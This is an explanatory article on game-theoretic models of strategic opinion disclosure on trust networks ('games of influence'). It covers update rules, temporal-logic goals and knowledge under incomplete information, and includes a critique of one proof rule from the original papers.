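# Games of influence: strategic social influence on a trust network under incomplete information

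## Opinions, trust and repeated games: the background

A game of influence is a mathematical model of a group whose members try to steer one another's opinions by choosing which of their own to show or hide. It comes from multi-agent systems, the part of computer science that deals with many decision-makers acting at once. The members, called agents, can be people or programs, including AI agents.

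Suppose a manager must judge whether a contract is safe to sign, and currently thinks it is not. She trusts an adviser and an accountant, and changes her mind only if everyone who speaks up disagrees with her. The adviser may stay silent but may not lie. He also thinks the contract is unsafe, but he earns a commission if she signs. If he speaks, he agrees with her and she keeps her opinion. If he stays silent and the accountant says the contract is safe, she changes her mind. The adviser has then, without lying, led her to an opinion he thinks is false. Whether this works depends on the accountant, whose view the adviser may not know. If the adviser believed the contract was safe, he would gain nothing by staying silent, because speaking would convince her unless the accountant openly agreed with her.

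Whether the contract is safe is an *issue*, a yes-or-no proposition usually written p. Each agent has a *private opinion* on it, 1 for true and 0 for false, and a *public opinion*, which the others see as 1, 0, or nothing if the agent hides it. The *trust network* is a set of arrows that shows who listens to whom. The adviser and the accountant are the manager's *influencers*, and her *update rule* is to yield only to unanimous disagreement. Grandi, Lorini and Perrussel (2016) write in *Strategic disclosure of opinions on a social network* that one agent can influence another only if the other trusts her.

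An agent may try to influence what others believe by choosing what to show, while the others do the same. Two established fields each provide about half of what is needed to work out what the agent can get them to believe, given its place in the network. Opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how views spread, provides the network. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in their survey *Opinion Dynamics*, define a model in this field as a graph, a set of starting opinions and a rule for updating them. Once these are fixed, opinions change according to the rule, sometimes with an element of chance, and no agent decides what to say. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks*, observe that existing models generally assume agents feed their true opinions into the process.

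Game theory models how players make decisions, but a standard game doesn't represent who trusts whose opinion. The closest model that Grandi and colleagues found in game theory is the iterated boolean game, in which each player controls its own true-or-false variables and sets them round after round in pursuit of a goal. No single player controls the manager's opinion in this way. The adviser and the accountant both influence it, and either may be unable to change it alone.

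### Three families of update rule

The oldest rule is averaging. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace it to the social psychologist French, who in the 1950s wanted a measure of a person's power over a group, and to DeGroot, who in 1974 wanted a simple way for experts to pool their probability estimates. Opinions are now numbers on a scale, not just 0 or 1. Agent i gives agent j a weight wᵢⱼ, the weights that i hands out (including one to itself) add up to 1, and i's next opinion is the weighted average of what everyone thinks now:

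xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Suppose the manager's opinion starts at 0. She gives a weight of 0.5 to her own opinion and 0.25 to that of each of her two influencers, whose opinions both stay at 1. Her next opinion is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5. In the following round it is 0.75, and it then keeps rising towards 1. If the accountant's opinion stays at 0 instead, hers approaches 0.5, halfway between the two influencers' opinions.

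A person's position in the network affects their influence in this model, even though nobody exploits it. Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example of French's type with three people in a row, each of whom averages their own opinion equally with those of their immediate neighbours. The three end in agreement, and the final opinion is 2/7 of the first person's starting opinion plus 3/7 of the middle person's plus 2/7 of the last person's. The middle person therefore has 1.5 times the influence of either of the others. More generally, if everybody gives some weight to their own opinion, the group reaches agreement from every starting point if and only if some member can influence all the others, directly or through a chain of people. No member can do this when two people never change their opinions, which is why the manager got stuck halfway.

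Real groups often fail to agree, and plain averaging has trouble with that unless someone is completely immovable. In the 1990s Friedkin and Johnsen added an anchor. Each agent has a fixed inner opinion uᵢ and a susceptibility λᵢ between 0 and 1, and mixes the social average with the anchor:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) uᵢ

This rule reduces to DeGroot's when λᵢ = 1, and the agent ignores everyone when λᵢ = 0. If the manager has an inner opinion of 0 and a susceptibility of 0.8, and both influencers are at 1, her opinion after one step is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. It settles at two thirds, never reaching 1. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that experiments on small and medium-sized groups have supported the rule, which they say is not true of many models of opinion formation.

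Shirzadi and colleagues describe the Friedkin–Johnsen agent as having a private opinion and an expressed one, but the formula determines the expressed opinion, whereas an adviser chooses what to say with an audience in mind. The DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen rules also have a well-known reading as games. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) sets out the simplest version, in which each agent has the payoff −½ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (s − yⱼ)², where s is the opinion it adopts and yⱼ are its neighbours' opinions. The choice that maximises this payoff is exactly DeGroot's average. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule follows in a similar way when the payoff also penalises distance from the agent's inner opinion. In these games, agents want only to be close to their neighbours' opinions and, in the second case, to their own inner opinion, and they have no preference about what anyone else ends up believing.

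Threshold rules, which go back to work by Granovetter and Schelling in 1978, suit yes-or-no opinions. An agent switches when enough of its influencers disagree with it. If two of its three influencers disagree, an agent that follows the majority switches, but one that requires unanimity does not. In the linear threshold model, one of many variants and common in research on viral marketing, influencers carry weights, each agent draws its threshold at random, and a switch is permanent. The manager follows the *unanimity rule*, the strictest threshold rule, and changes her opinion only if all the influencers who show theirs disagree with her.

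A threshold rule also handles silence easily, because it can count only the influencers who spoke. The averaging formulas need a number from every influencer to whom the agent gives weight, so the modeller has to make a further assumption when an opinion is hidden. Silence matters most under unanimity, where the manager keeps her opinion if even one influencer publicly shares it. Each influencer who agrees with her can therefore veto a change in her opinion, but gives up that veto by staying silent.

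The unanimity rule makes the model less realistic, because a person who hears from ten trusted people keeps their opinion even when nine of them disagree with it. Grandi and colleagues adopt unanimity for simplicity and point out that other quotas, such as a majority, would fit the same framework. However, most of the results they go on to prove are about unanimity and may not hold under other rules.

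### Repeated games, missing information and equilibrium

A game, in the technical sense, is any situation in which several parties each make a choice and the result for each depends on what all of them choose. In a repeated game they choose again and again, so a move can pay off later. A game of influence goes on for ever, one round after another, and opinions carry over from round to round. If the manager comes round this week, the people who trust her may follow next week, and the adviser may have had them in mind all along. (Many game theorists keep "repeated game" for identical rounds and would call this a dynamic or stochastic game. Grandi and colleagues use the term more loosely.)

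Each agent has a *goal* rather than a points total. A goal is a condition on how opinions develop over time, and the agent either attains it or doesn't. One agent might want the whole group to agree about p at some point in the future, while another might want two particular agents to have the same opinion about p for good.

*Incomplete information* means that an agent does not know something that matters to the game, here the other agents' hidden opinions. When the accountant has said nothing, the adviser does not know whether the accountant thinks the contract is safe. If the accountant speaks, he will help the adviser's scheme if he thinks the contract is safe and wreck it if he thinks it is unsafe. The adviser needs a plan that makes sense despite this uncertainty.

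A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Goals are all or nothing, so an agent gains only by turning failure into success. An equilibrium can be a poor outcome for everybody. Suppose the manager also trusts a lawyer, who says openly that the contract is safe. The adviser and the accountant both think it unsafe and say so, though all three want the manager to sign. She keeps her doubts because two of the three share them. If either the adviser or the accountant goes quiet alone, the other still supports her doubts, and the lawyer cannot help by going quiet either. This is therefore an equilibrium, and all three fail. If the adviser and the accountant both kept silent, the manager would hear only the lawyer and would sign. That is also an equilibrium, and all three prefer it. They need some way to move from the first equilibrium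 to the second, which the definition of equilibrium does not provide.

### How the model came about

The model descends directly from a non-strategic one in *Propositional Opinion Diffusion* (Grandi, Lorini and Perrussel, 2015). That earlier model describes groups whose members hold yes-or-no opinions on several issues, which may be logically linked. The running example is a residence with room for a swimming pool or a tennis court but not both. Ann wants the tennis court and listens only to herself. Jesse wants the pool but copies Ann. Bob wants neither and listens to both of them. In the first round Jesse switches to the tennis court, while Bob keeps his opinion because Ann and Jesse disagreed. In the second round Bob switches to the tennis court too, and opinions stop changing.

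*Propositional Opinion Diffusion* studies the networks on which opinions are bound to settle like this. One result is that, for a wide class of update rules, opinions stop changing on networks with no circles of influence other than agents who listen to themselves. The number of rounds this takes depends on the longest distance across the network. The agents do not have to end in agreement. In a talk of the same title that March, Grandi (2015) said of himself and his co-authors, "We are not obsessed with consensus", and listed strategic reasoning among the possible uses of the model. At that stage, however, opinions were public by definition, so agents had no private opinions to hide.

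The 2016 paper separated what an agent thinks from what it shows, gave the agents goals, and let them reveal or hide their opinions in every round. The authors called the result "an infinite repeated game with incomplete information". They presented it at a small specialist meeting, the 4th International Workshop on Strategic Reasoning, and it appears in the workshop's proceedings.

A year later the three published a conference paper with the same title and a fourth author, Arianna Novaro. Unlike the first paper, the 2017 version of *Strategic Disclosure of Opinions on a Social Network* assumes *complete* information, meaning that every agent may act on every opinion, including the hidden ones. The four call this a simplifying assumption and grant that a more realistic model would restrict agents to strategies based on what they can see. The assumption also changes what hiding an opinion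 means. If the accountant already knows what the adviser thinks, the adviser's silence keeps no secret from him, and the four suggest reading it as a decision not to use one's influence, and revealing as an attempt to persuade.

The 2021 journal article, *Games of Influence*, presents both models, one with incomplete and one with complete information. A strategy that depends on the accountant's hidden opinion is legitimate in the 2017 game, but the adviser cannot carry it out in the 2016 game. A guarantee that relies on such a strategy therefore does not carry over to the 2016 game.

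This is a small line of work, by three or four authors over about six years, and they have been frank about its limits. In his May talk *Opinion Diffusion as Aggregation*, Grandi (2017) said that it is very hard to establish when strategic solutions exist by restricting the shape of the network or the goals, and that the group had "only limited results" of that kind.

Much of the relevant theory comes from economics and control theory instead. Opinions there are usually numbers, and the agent decides how far to exaggerate, whereas the adviser had to decide whether to speak at all. Munif, Couthures and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics*, come from control theory and build on Crawford and Sobel's economic model of "cheap talk", in which a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's cannot credibly reveal everything. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti,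 who are electrical engineers, penalize misreporting, an idea they take from economic work on penalties for lying. Researchers in these fields do not always seem to be aware of each other's work. Munif and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously derived the step from private opinion to public signal from the agents' incentives. That may well be right for the form of a numerical signal, but agents in the games of influence, introduced ten years earlier, already chose strategically between the simpler options of showing an opinion and hiding it.

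## The game defined, step by step

The 2016 and 2017 versions of the game differ in what agents know about one another and in a few details of how they act. Otherwise, their definitions are the same. Both begin with a finite set of agents, N = {1, …, n}, and a finite set of issues, I = {p₁, …, pₘ}.

### Opinions, visibility and trust

Agent i's private opinion is a function Bᵢ that assigns 1 (true) or 0 (false) to every issue p, so no agent is undecided on any issue. Grandi and colleagues mention that, besides beliefs, these values could represent ballots in a referendum with several questions or preferences between alternatives.

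A second function, Vᵢ, is the agent's visibility. It is 1 for each issue on which i shows its opinion and 0 for each issue on which i hides it. Together the two functions give i's public opinion:

Pᵢ(p) = Bᵢ(p) if Vᵢ(p) = 1, and Pᵢ(p) = ? if Vᵢ(p) = 0

The question mark stands for a hidden opinion, not for doubt. The formula also rules out lying, because a visible opinion always equals the private one. If an agent changes its mind while its opinion is visible, the others automatically see the new opinion. An agent's opinion is visible to all the others or to none of them, so the adviser in the contract example cannot tell the manager what he thinks and keep it from the accountant.

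The trust network is a set E of arrows between agents. An arrow (i, j) runs from an influencer i to an agent j who trusts i. Inf(j) is the set of j's influencers. No arrow runs from an agent to itself. An agent's own opinion enters through the update rule instead, whereas in the swimming-pool example from 2015, Ann listened to herself. The arrows have no weights and are the same for every issue.

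A *state* S = (B, V) consists of every agent's private opinions and visibilities at one moment. With n agents and m issues there are 2²ⁿᵐ possible states, which is 64 for three agents and one issue and more than 10¹⁸ for ten agents and three issues. In the 2016 game, an agent cannot distinguish states that differ only in what the others are hiding.

### One round

All agents act at the same time. In the 2016 version, Grandi and colleagues let each agent choose reveal(p) or hide(p) for a single issue p, or skip. In the 2017 version, an agent can reveal its opinions on some issues and hide those on others in the same round. With three issues, this raises the number of options per round from 7 to 27. Under the 2016 rules, an agent who wants to show one opinion and hide another needs two rounds, and the other agents may have changed their opinions in between. Skipping leaves the agent's visibilities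 as they were, so an agent who was already showing an opinion goes on showing it.

The actions first change the visibility V to V′. The public opinions for the round are then determined by V′ and the old private opinions. Each agent then applies its update rule to its own opinion and its influencers' public opinions. All agents update simultaneously, which gives the new private opinions B′ and the new state (B′, V′).

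Under the unanimity rule, agent i's next opinion on p depends on which influencers show theirs:

- If none of them shows an opinion on p, i keeps its own.
- If all those who show an opinion on p have the same one, i adopts it.
- If those who show an opinion on p disagree with one another, i keeps its own.

The number of speakers makes no difference, as long as there is at least one. An agent with ten influencers adopts the opinion of a single speaker if the other nine are silent, just as it would if all ten expressed that opinion.

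Suppose agent i thinks p is false and trusts only j, who thinks p is true, and k, who thinks p is false. Neither j nor k trusts anybody, so their opinions never change. If both speak, i hears one opinion on each side and keeps its own. If k hides its opinion, i hears only j's and switches to thinking p is true. The table gives i's next opinion in every case, including those where i already thinks p is true.

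| Who shows an opinion | i's next opinion, if it is now 0 | i's next opinion, if it is now 1 |
|---|---|---|
| j and k | 0 | 1 |
| only j | 1 | 1 |
| only k | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 1 |

Staying silent is therefore a move that can change another agent's opinion. If k wants i to believe p, even though k does not believe it, k can succeed only by hiding its opinion while j speaks. A single round of silence can also have a lasting effect. Once i has switched to p, k can change i's opinion back only by speaking in a round when j is silent, because i keeps its new opinion whenever its influencers disagree.

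Speaking, on the other hand, often has no effect. Under unanimity, an influencer who speaks makes a difference only if nobody else is speaking to the listener or if everyone else who speaks takes the other side. In Grandi and colleagues' 2017 example of a round, j and k both think p is true, and j has already revealed this opinion. Then k reveals its opinion too, and i switches to p, but i would have switched anyway because j's opinion was enough.

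Grandi and colleagues point out that, because agents update simultaneously, two agents who trust only each other can disagree for ever. If they disagree and both speak, each adopts the other's opinion, so they still disagree. If both keep speaking, they swap back in the next round, and so on.

### Goals over time

As the rounds go on, they produce a *history*, an infinite sequence of states H₀, H₁, H₂ and so on. A goal is a statement about the history in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language that computer scientists use to describe how systems behave over time. The simplest statements are op(i, p), "agent i thinks p is true", and vis(i, p), "agent i's opinion on p is visible". An agent's goal can combine these with "not" and "and", and with four expressions about time:

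- *Next* φ: φ is true in the next state.
- φ *until* ψ: ψ is true now or in some later state, and φ is true in every state before that.
- *Eventually* φ: φ is true now or in some later state.
- *Always* φ: φ is true now and in every later state.

"Next" and "until" are the basic operators, and the other two are abbreviations. "Eventually φ" is an "until" that requires nothing to hold before φ does, and "always φ" means that "eventually not φ" is false.

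If the manager signs as soon as she thinks the contract is safe, the adviser's goal is *eventually* op(manager, safe). If she can still back out after signing, he needs *eventually always* op(manager, safe), which means that from some round on she always thinks the contract is safe. Reversing the two words gives a weaker goal, *always eventually* op(manager, safe), which the adviser attains even if she keeps losing confidence, provided she always regains it. Goals can also be about who shows an opinion. If the accountant wants the manager to keep her doubts until he has shown his opinion, he has the goal *not* op(manager, safe) *until* vis(accountant, safe).

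In 2017 Grandi and colleagues concentrate on two kinds of goal. One is lasting consensus in a group C on an issue p:

*eventually always* (everyone in C thinks p is true, or everyone in C thinks p is false)

This means that from some round on, the members of C never disagree about p. They can all think it true or all think it false, and can even change their minds as long as they all do so in the same round. With several issues, the formula is stricter than the word "consensus" suggests, because everyone in C must think that all the issues are true, or everyone must think that all of them are false. A group that permanently agreed that p is true and q is false would fail this condition. Giving an agent a separate consensus goal for each issue avoids this problem.

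The other goal is agent i's lasting influence over a group C:

*eventually always* (if i thinks p is true, then *next* everyone in C thinks p is true; and if i thinks p is false, then *next* everyone in C thinks p is false)

Agent i's influence goal is met if, from some round on, everyone in C holds in each round the opinion i held in the round before. Agents can meet this goal while disagreeing forever. The two agents who keep swapping opinions never reach consensus, but each has lasting influence over the other, because each always adopts the other's previous opinion.

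Consensus does not guarantee influence either. Suppose two further agents, i and c, both trust the same swapper and no one else, and that swapper always speaks. From the next round on, i and c agree, but they both switch opinions every round. c's next opinion is then always the opposite of i's current one, so i has no lasting influence over c.

The influence formula describes a pattern of opinions, regardless of what causes it. Grandi and colleagues give an example with four agents in a row, where each agent after the first trusts only the one before it. Their opinions on p start as 0, 1, 0, 1. Agent 1 always speaks, and agent 3 speaks except when the first three agree. Agent 2 wants lasting influence over agent 4. If agent 2 always speaks, the opinions become 0, 0, 1, 0 and then 0, 0, 0, 1. Agent 3 then stops speaking, so agent 4 stays at 1 while agent 2 stays at 0, and agent 2 fails to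 gain lasting influence.

If agent 2 instead hides its opinion in the opening round, agent 3 hears nothing and stays at 0. Agent 4 copies agent 3, and agent 2 copies agent 1. All four are now at 0 and stay there, so agent 2 has achieved its goal, even though it gave up its original opinion and agent 4 got its opinion from agent 3. "Influence" in this sense can mean only that two agents end up with the same opinion.

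A game of influence is the list (N, I, E, F, S₀, γ₁, …, γₙ), where F contains each agent's update rule, S₀ is the initial state and γᵢ is agent i's goal. Grandi and colleagues (2017) allow only goals that begin with "next" or "until" (including "eventually"), because no agent can influence the initial state.

Each agent follows a strategy, which is a rule for choosing actions. With a *memory-less* strategy the action depends only on the current state, and with a *perfect-recall* strategy it can depend on the whole history so far. An agent with a memory-less strategy can alternate between speaking and silence, because its own visibility is part of the state. But it cannot wait silently for three rounds and then speak if nothing else changes in the meantime. The game involves no chance, so the initial state and one strategy per agent determine the entire history and which agents achieve their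 goals.

### What the definition leaves out

Lying is the omission that Grandi and colleagues mention themselves, and in both versions they suggest it as a topic for future work.

The model also doesn't represent whether p is true, so it can show whether the group ends up in agreement but not whether it ends up right. It doesn't represent new evidence either. An agent can change its opinion only by adopting that of its influencers, so an agent without influencers never changes its mind, and if everyone agrees on p at the start, no one ever changes their opinion on it. If the manager's lawyer found a dangerous clause in the contract halfway through, the modeller would have to start a new game with different initial opinions.

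Beliefs have no degrees, so a manager who is 51% sure that the contract is unsafe and one who is 99% sure both have the opinion 0, and the same unanimous disagreement changes either one's mind at once. The game therefore cannot represent gradual persuasion, which the averaging rules capture well. If an influencer fails to convince the manager in one round, repeating the same opinion to her has no effect unless somebody else stops speaking.

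Goals are also all-or-nothing, so an agent who wants to convince ten colleagues and convinces nine fails as completely as one who convinces nobody. An "eventually" goal counts equally however late the agent attains it, and neither speaking nor staying silent lowers an agent's payoff. In Łukasiewicz games, by contrast, a goal can be partly true, and the player's payoff is its degree of truth. These games are among the variants covered in *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017). *Equilibria for Games with Combined Qualitative and Quantitative Objectives* (2020) covers players whose objectives have both a yes-or-no part and a numerical part. A similar extension would let an adviser prefer an early signature to a late one.

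The trust network stays the same for the whole game. If the manager finds out that the adviser kept quiet to earn his commission, she trusts him just as much in the next round. Trust also applies equally to every issue, so she can't rely on an accountant about money and ignore him about law. Agents can't react against someone they distrust, because they can only trust or ignore each other.

Finally, Grandi and colleagues assume for simplicity that the issues have no logical connection, although their earlier model allowed one. The assumption matters more once agents can choose which opinions to show. Suppose that in the swimming-pool example Jesse wants only the pool and trusts only Ann, who wants only the tennis court. If Ann shows her opinion on the tennis court and hides the one on the pool, Jesse adopts her opinion on the court and keeps his own on the pool. He now wants both, but there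 is room for only one. If the rule updates each issue separately, Ann can cause such a contradiction without saying anything false.

### Two models that look similar

In an ordinary Boolean game, each player has a goal that depends on everybody's true-or-false variables, and all players set their own variables once, at the same time. *Iterated Boolean Games*, by Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge, extends this so that players set their variables in every round and have goals written in LTL. The goals in games of influence follow this approach. The paper's strategies are finite-state machines, which have limited memory. Such a machine can wait three rounds before acting, but it cannot keep a complete record of a history that grows without end.

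Games of influence differ from iterated Boolean games in which variables the agents control. *Relaxing Exclusive Control in Boolean Games* (Belardinelli, Grandi and colleagues, 2017) describes both models in a common notation. In an iterated Boolean game, exactly one player controls each variable, and the next state consists of the values the players have chosen. In a game of influence, agent i controls only its visibility variables vis(i, p), which determine which of its opinions it shows. No agent directly controls any opinion variable op(i, p), not even its own.

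Belardinelli and colleagues also show how to translate one kind of game into the other. They add a dummy agent who owns all the opinion variables and sets them as the update rule requires. They also split each round into two steps, with the ordinary agents acting first and the dummy agent second. Every variable then has one owner again. The translation assumes the dummy agent can see everything, and Belardinelli and colleagues leave open whether it still works when agents have imperfect information.

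In the opposite direction, Grandi and colleagues conjecture that iterated Boolean games can be expressed as games of influence with perfect-recall strategies. Their idea is to use only goals about visibility, so that opinions don't affect whether a goal is met and each agent fully controls the visibility of its own opinions.

A different model shares the name. Irfan and Ortiz (2018), in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*, use "influence games" for situations in which each person i chooses an action xᵢ, either 1 (such as taking up smoking) or −1 (not doing so). Person j has an influence of wⱼᵢ on person i, which can be negative, and i has a threshold bᵢ. In the simplest version, i's payoff is

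xᵢ (Σⱼ wⱼᵢ xⱼ − bᵢ)

Person i therefore does best to choose 1 if the total influence is above the threshold and −1 if it is below. If the two are equal, both choices are equally good. Suppose j and k from the worked round each have an influence of 1 on i, and i's threshold is 0. If j chooses 1 and k chooses −1, the total is 0 and i is indifferent. Person k cannot withhold influence, because everyone must choose 1 or −1 and there is no equivalent of hiding.

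In Irfan and Ortiz's model, the person being influenced makes the strategic choice, and wants only an action that suits what the others are doing. In Grandi and colleagues' game, the influencers choose strategically to change what someone else thinks, and the person they influence follows a fixed rule.

Irfan and Ortiz also deliberately leave out the process by which people arrive at their actions. They apply their model to the US Supreme Court and the US Senate, where they think it would be hard to get an accurate account of how a deal came about, and harder to express it mathematically. Instead, they define a stable outcome as a Nash equilibrium of the game. They call a set of people most influential if fixing those people's actions leaves the desired outcome as the only stable one, and they prefer small sets. In one of their examples, fixing the actions of two people at the edges of the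 network is enough.

An equilibrium in Grandi and colleagues' game need not be stable in this sense. Consider two people who influence only each other, each with an influence of 1 and a threshold of 0. In Irfan and Ortiz's model, they must choose the same action in equilibrium, because each would gain by switching if they differed. In Grandi and colleagues' model, if the two disagree at the start and both always speak, they swap opinions for ever. If each wants lasting influence over the other, both attain their goals, so neither can gain by changing strategy and their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

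## What agents do not know, and what silence gives away

In the 2016 game, an agent must plan for every opinion that the others might be hiding. Grandi and colleagues define these possibilities by comparing states, and they base both the agents' strategies and a formal notion of knowledge on that comparison.

### States that look the same

Agent i cannot distinguish the state S = (B, V) from the state S′ = (B′, V′), written S ~ᵢ S′, when all of the following hold:

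- i has the same opinions in both states.
- Every agent shows and hides its opinions on the same issues in both states.
- Any opinion that another agent shows is the same in both states.

The states that agent i considers possible differ only in the opinions the others hide, so if they hide h opinions in total, i must consider 2ʰ states. In the earlier example where i trusts j and k, suppose i and j show their opinions on p and k hides its own. Agent i then considers two states possible, one for each opinion k might have. Agent k considers only one possible, because it knows its own opinion and can see the other two.

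The trust network has no effect on what agents can see. The adviser sees whatever the accountant shows, even if neither trusts the other.

An agent cannot act on a difference it cannot see, so its strategy must prescribe the same action in all states that look the same to it. Such a strategy is called *uniform*, and every strategy in the 2016 game has to be uniform. A small change to the contract example shows how restrictive this is. Suppose the manager trusts only the adviser, and the adviser and the accountant trust nobody. The adviser thinks the contract is safe, the manager thinks it is unsafe, and the accountant hides his opinion throughout. The adviser no longer cares whether the manager signs, but wants her to agree with the accountant from some round on.

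The adviser should speak if the accountant thinks the contract is safe, and keep quiet if the accountant thinks it is unsafe, because in that case the manager already agrees with the accountant. In the 2017 game, the adviser has complete information, so he does whichever is right. In the 2016 game, he can't tell the two cases apart, so he has to do the same thing in both and fails in one of them.

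Oddly, the adviser has a winning strategy in either case. Always speaking wins in one state and always hiding wins in the other, but he cannot tell which state he is in. Grandi and colleagues therefore add a stricter notion, a winning strategy that works from every initial state the agent cannot distinguish from the real one. An agent with such a strategy knows that it will attain its goal. The adviser has none. (The model attaches no probabilities to the possible states, so agents without a sure win compare strategies by their worst outcomes.)

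### When an agent knows something

Goals in the 2016 game can also be about knowledge. The formula Kᵢ α means "agent i knows that α", and it is true when α is true in every state that i cannot distinguish from the current one. The statement α can be about opinions, visibility and other agents' knowledge, but not about time. So an agent can have the goal that the adviser will *eventually* know what the accountant thinks, but not that the adviser knows now what the manager will think later.

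For a single opinion of another agent j, knowledge comes down to visibility:

Kᵢ op(j, p) is true exactly when op(j, p) and vis(j, p) are both true

Agent i always knows its own opinions and the issues on which each agent is hiding its opinion. If another agent j shows its opinion on an issue, that opinion is the same in every state i considers possible, but if j hides it, j holds the opposite opinion in at least one of those states. Once j shows an opinion, everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.

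Grandi and colleagues want to remove the knowledge operator from every goal so that methods for ordinary linear temporal logic apply. Their algorithm moves Kᵢ inwards until it stands in front of single opinions and visibilities, then replaces each resulting formula as above. Moving Kᵢ past "and" is valid, since knowing "A and B" is the same as knowing A and knowing B. To move it past "or", they use the rule that knowing "A or B" is the same as knowing A or knowing B, provided that neither A nor B contains a knowledge operator.

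This rule is false. Let A be "j thinks p is true" and B be "j does not think p is true", and suppose j hides its opinion. Agent i knows that A or B is true, because every agent has an opinion on every issue, but not which. Neither statement is about knowledge, so the example meets the rule's condition. The error in the proof sketch is the assumption that, if the relevant opinions are all hidden, A and B are both false in some state that i considers possible, since there is no such state here.

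The problem also affects statements that are not true by logic alone. Suppose the accountant shows that he thinks the contract is safe, while the lawyer hides her opinion. The adviser then knows that the lawyer or the accountant thinks it is safe, and the algorithm gets this right because he knows the second half. The same fact can be written as "the lawyer thinks it is safe, or she does not and the accountant does". The adviser knows neither half of this version, since both depend on the lawyer's hidden opinion, so the algorithm wrongly gives the result that he does not know the whole statement. A player could therefore attain or miss the same goal depending on how the modeller worded it.

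The rule holds when A and B have no hidden opinion in common. If i knows neither A nor B, some combination of hidden opinions makes A false and some combination makes B false. The two combinations involve different opinions, so they can occur together, and i does not know "A or B" either. Any statement can be rewritten so that this narrower rule is enough, but the result can be exponentially longer, whereas the 2016 paper claims a translation of manageable length. No fast translation can work for every statement unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. When everybody else hides everything, i knows a statement about their opinions exactly when it is true whatever those opinions are, and nobody knows a fast way to check that. The paper's bound on memory still holds, because a computer can check the possible states one at a time.

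Grandi and colleagues left out the knowledge operator in 2017. In the incomplete-information model of *Games of Influence*, this kind of translation would be safe only with the narrower rule.

### What the agents forget

The knowledge operator depends only on the current state. Suppose the accountant shows that he thinks the contract is safe, then hides this opinion in the next round. The adviser saw the opinion, and the accountant cannot have changed his mind since, because he trusts nobody. Yet according to the formula, the adviser no longer knows what the accountant thinks.

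Grandi and colleagues state that comparing whole histories instead of single states would not change what agents know, but this example is a counterexample. The accountant thinks the contract is safe in every history that matches what the adviser has seen, so under the history-based definition the adviser still knows the accountant's opinion. That definition is also flawed because it compares future rounds as well as past ones. If the accountant is going to reveal his opinion tomorrow, the adviser counts as knowing it today. A workable definition would compare histories only up to the present round.

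An agent who understands the game could work out other hidden opinions too. Suppose the manager trusts only the lawyer, the lawyer has just said the contract is safe, and the manager hides her own opinion. Anyone who knows the network and the unanimity rule can tell that she now thinks it is safe. Under the formula, her opinion still counts as unknown, because the proof allows for every state that matches what an agent sees, including states the update rule could never produce.

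Strategies in the 2016 game are memory-less, so they have the same limitation. An agent can partly get round this by using its own visibility to record what it has seen. Suppose the adviser wants the manager to agree with the accountant, who shows his opinion only briefly. The adviser can start out silent, reveal his own opinion if he sees that the accountant thinks the contract is safe, hide it if he sees the opposite, and skip whenever the accountant is hiding. Skipping leaves the adviser's opinion revealed or hidden, as he wants it, after the accountant has fallen silent. This works because the visibility that records what he saw is also the visibility he wants. In other cases, keeping a record this way would change what his listeners learn from him.

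### What a listener can infer from silence

The 2016 definition leaves out another source of information, the decision to hide. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the classic argument about it in 1981. It concerns sellers who can prove the quality of their goods and cannot lie about it, but may keep quiet.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, 2.5. Sellers of quality 3 and 4 would earn more by proving their quality, so they do. Buyers then expect a silent seller's goods to be worth 1.5, so the seller of quality 2 proves it too. Only the seller of quality 1 has no reason to speak, and buyers who follow this reasoning treat silence as proof of the lowest quality. Economists call this *unravelling*.

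With a yes-or-no issue, inferring an opinion from silence takes only one step. If a speaker cannot lie and a listener knows that he wants her to believe p, she can infer from his silence that he thinks p is false, because he would have shown his opinion if he thought p was true.

This undermines the adviser's original scheme, in which he thinks the contract is unsafe and keeps quiet to earn his commission. If the manager knows about the commission, she can infer from his silence that he thinks the contract is unsafe. If she then counted his silence as a vote for "unsafe", the accountant's favourable opinion would no longer be unanimous and she would keep her doubts. In the game of influence she never does this, because the unanimity rule treats a silent influencer as absent. The adviser's power over her therefore depends partly on her not asking why he is quiet, which is a reasonable assumption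 for some listeners but not for an experienced manager who knows how advisers are paid.

The update rule does not include inferences from silence, and the other agents in the game do not draw them either, although they choose strategies. In one equilibrium that Grandi and colleagues construct, every agent wants all the others to think p is true, and an agent reveals its opinion if it thinks p is true and hides it otherwise. Anybody who knew these strategies could work out every agent's opinion from whether it is silent. The hidden opinions nevertheless remain unknown to the other agents under the paper's definition of indistinguishability.

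The accounting researcher Ronald Dye gave the best-known reply to the disclosure argument in 1985, when he pointed out that a silent person may have nothing to disclose. Suppose the adviser has examined 50 of 100 contracts and found 25 safe and 25 unsafe, and the manager can't tell which ones he examined. The adviser speaks up about the 25 he found safe and is silent about the other 75. He has a bad opinion of only 25 of those 75, or one in three. His silence about a contract makes the manager somewhat more suspicious of it without settling the matter, so he can hide bad news among the contracts he never examined. If he had examined 90 of the 100 and again found half of them unsafe, he would be silent about 55 and have a bad opinion of 45 of those, or 82%.

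Dye's reply doesn't apply to the game of influence, because every agent has an opinion on every issue. The modeller would need to add a third private value, "no opinion", that other agents couldn't distinguish from a hidden 0 or 1. Silence could then mean that an agent had no opinion, as it often does in real groups.

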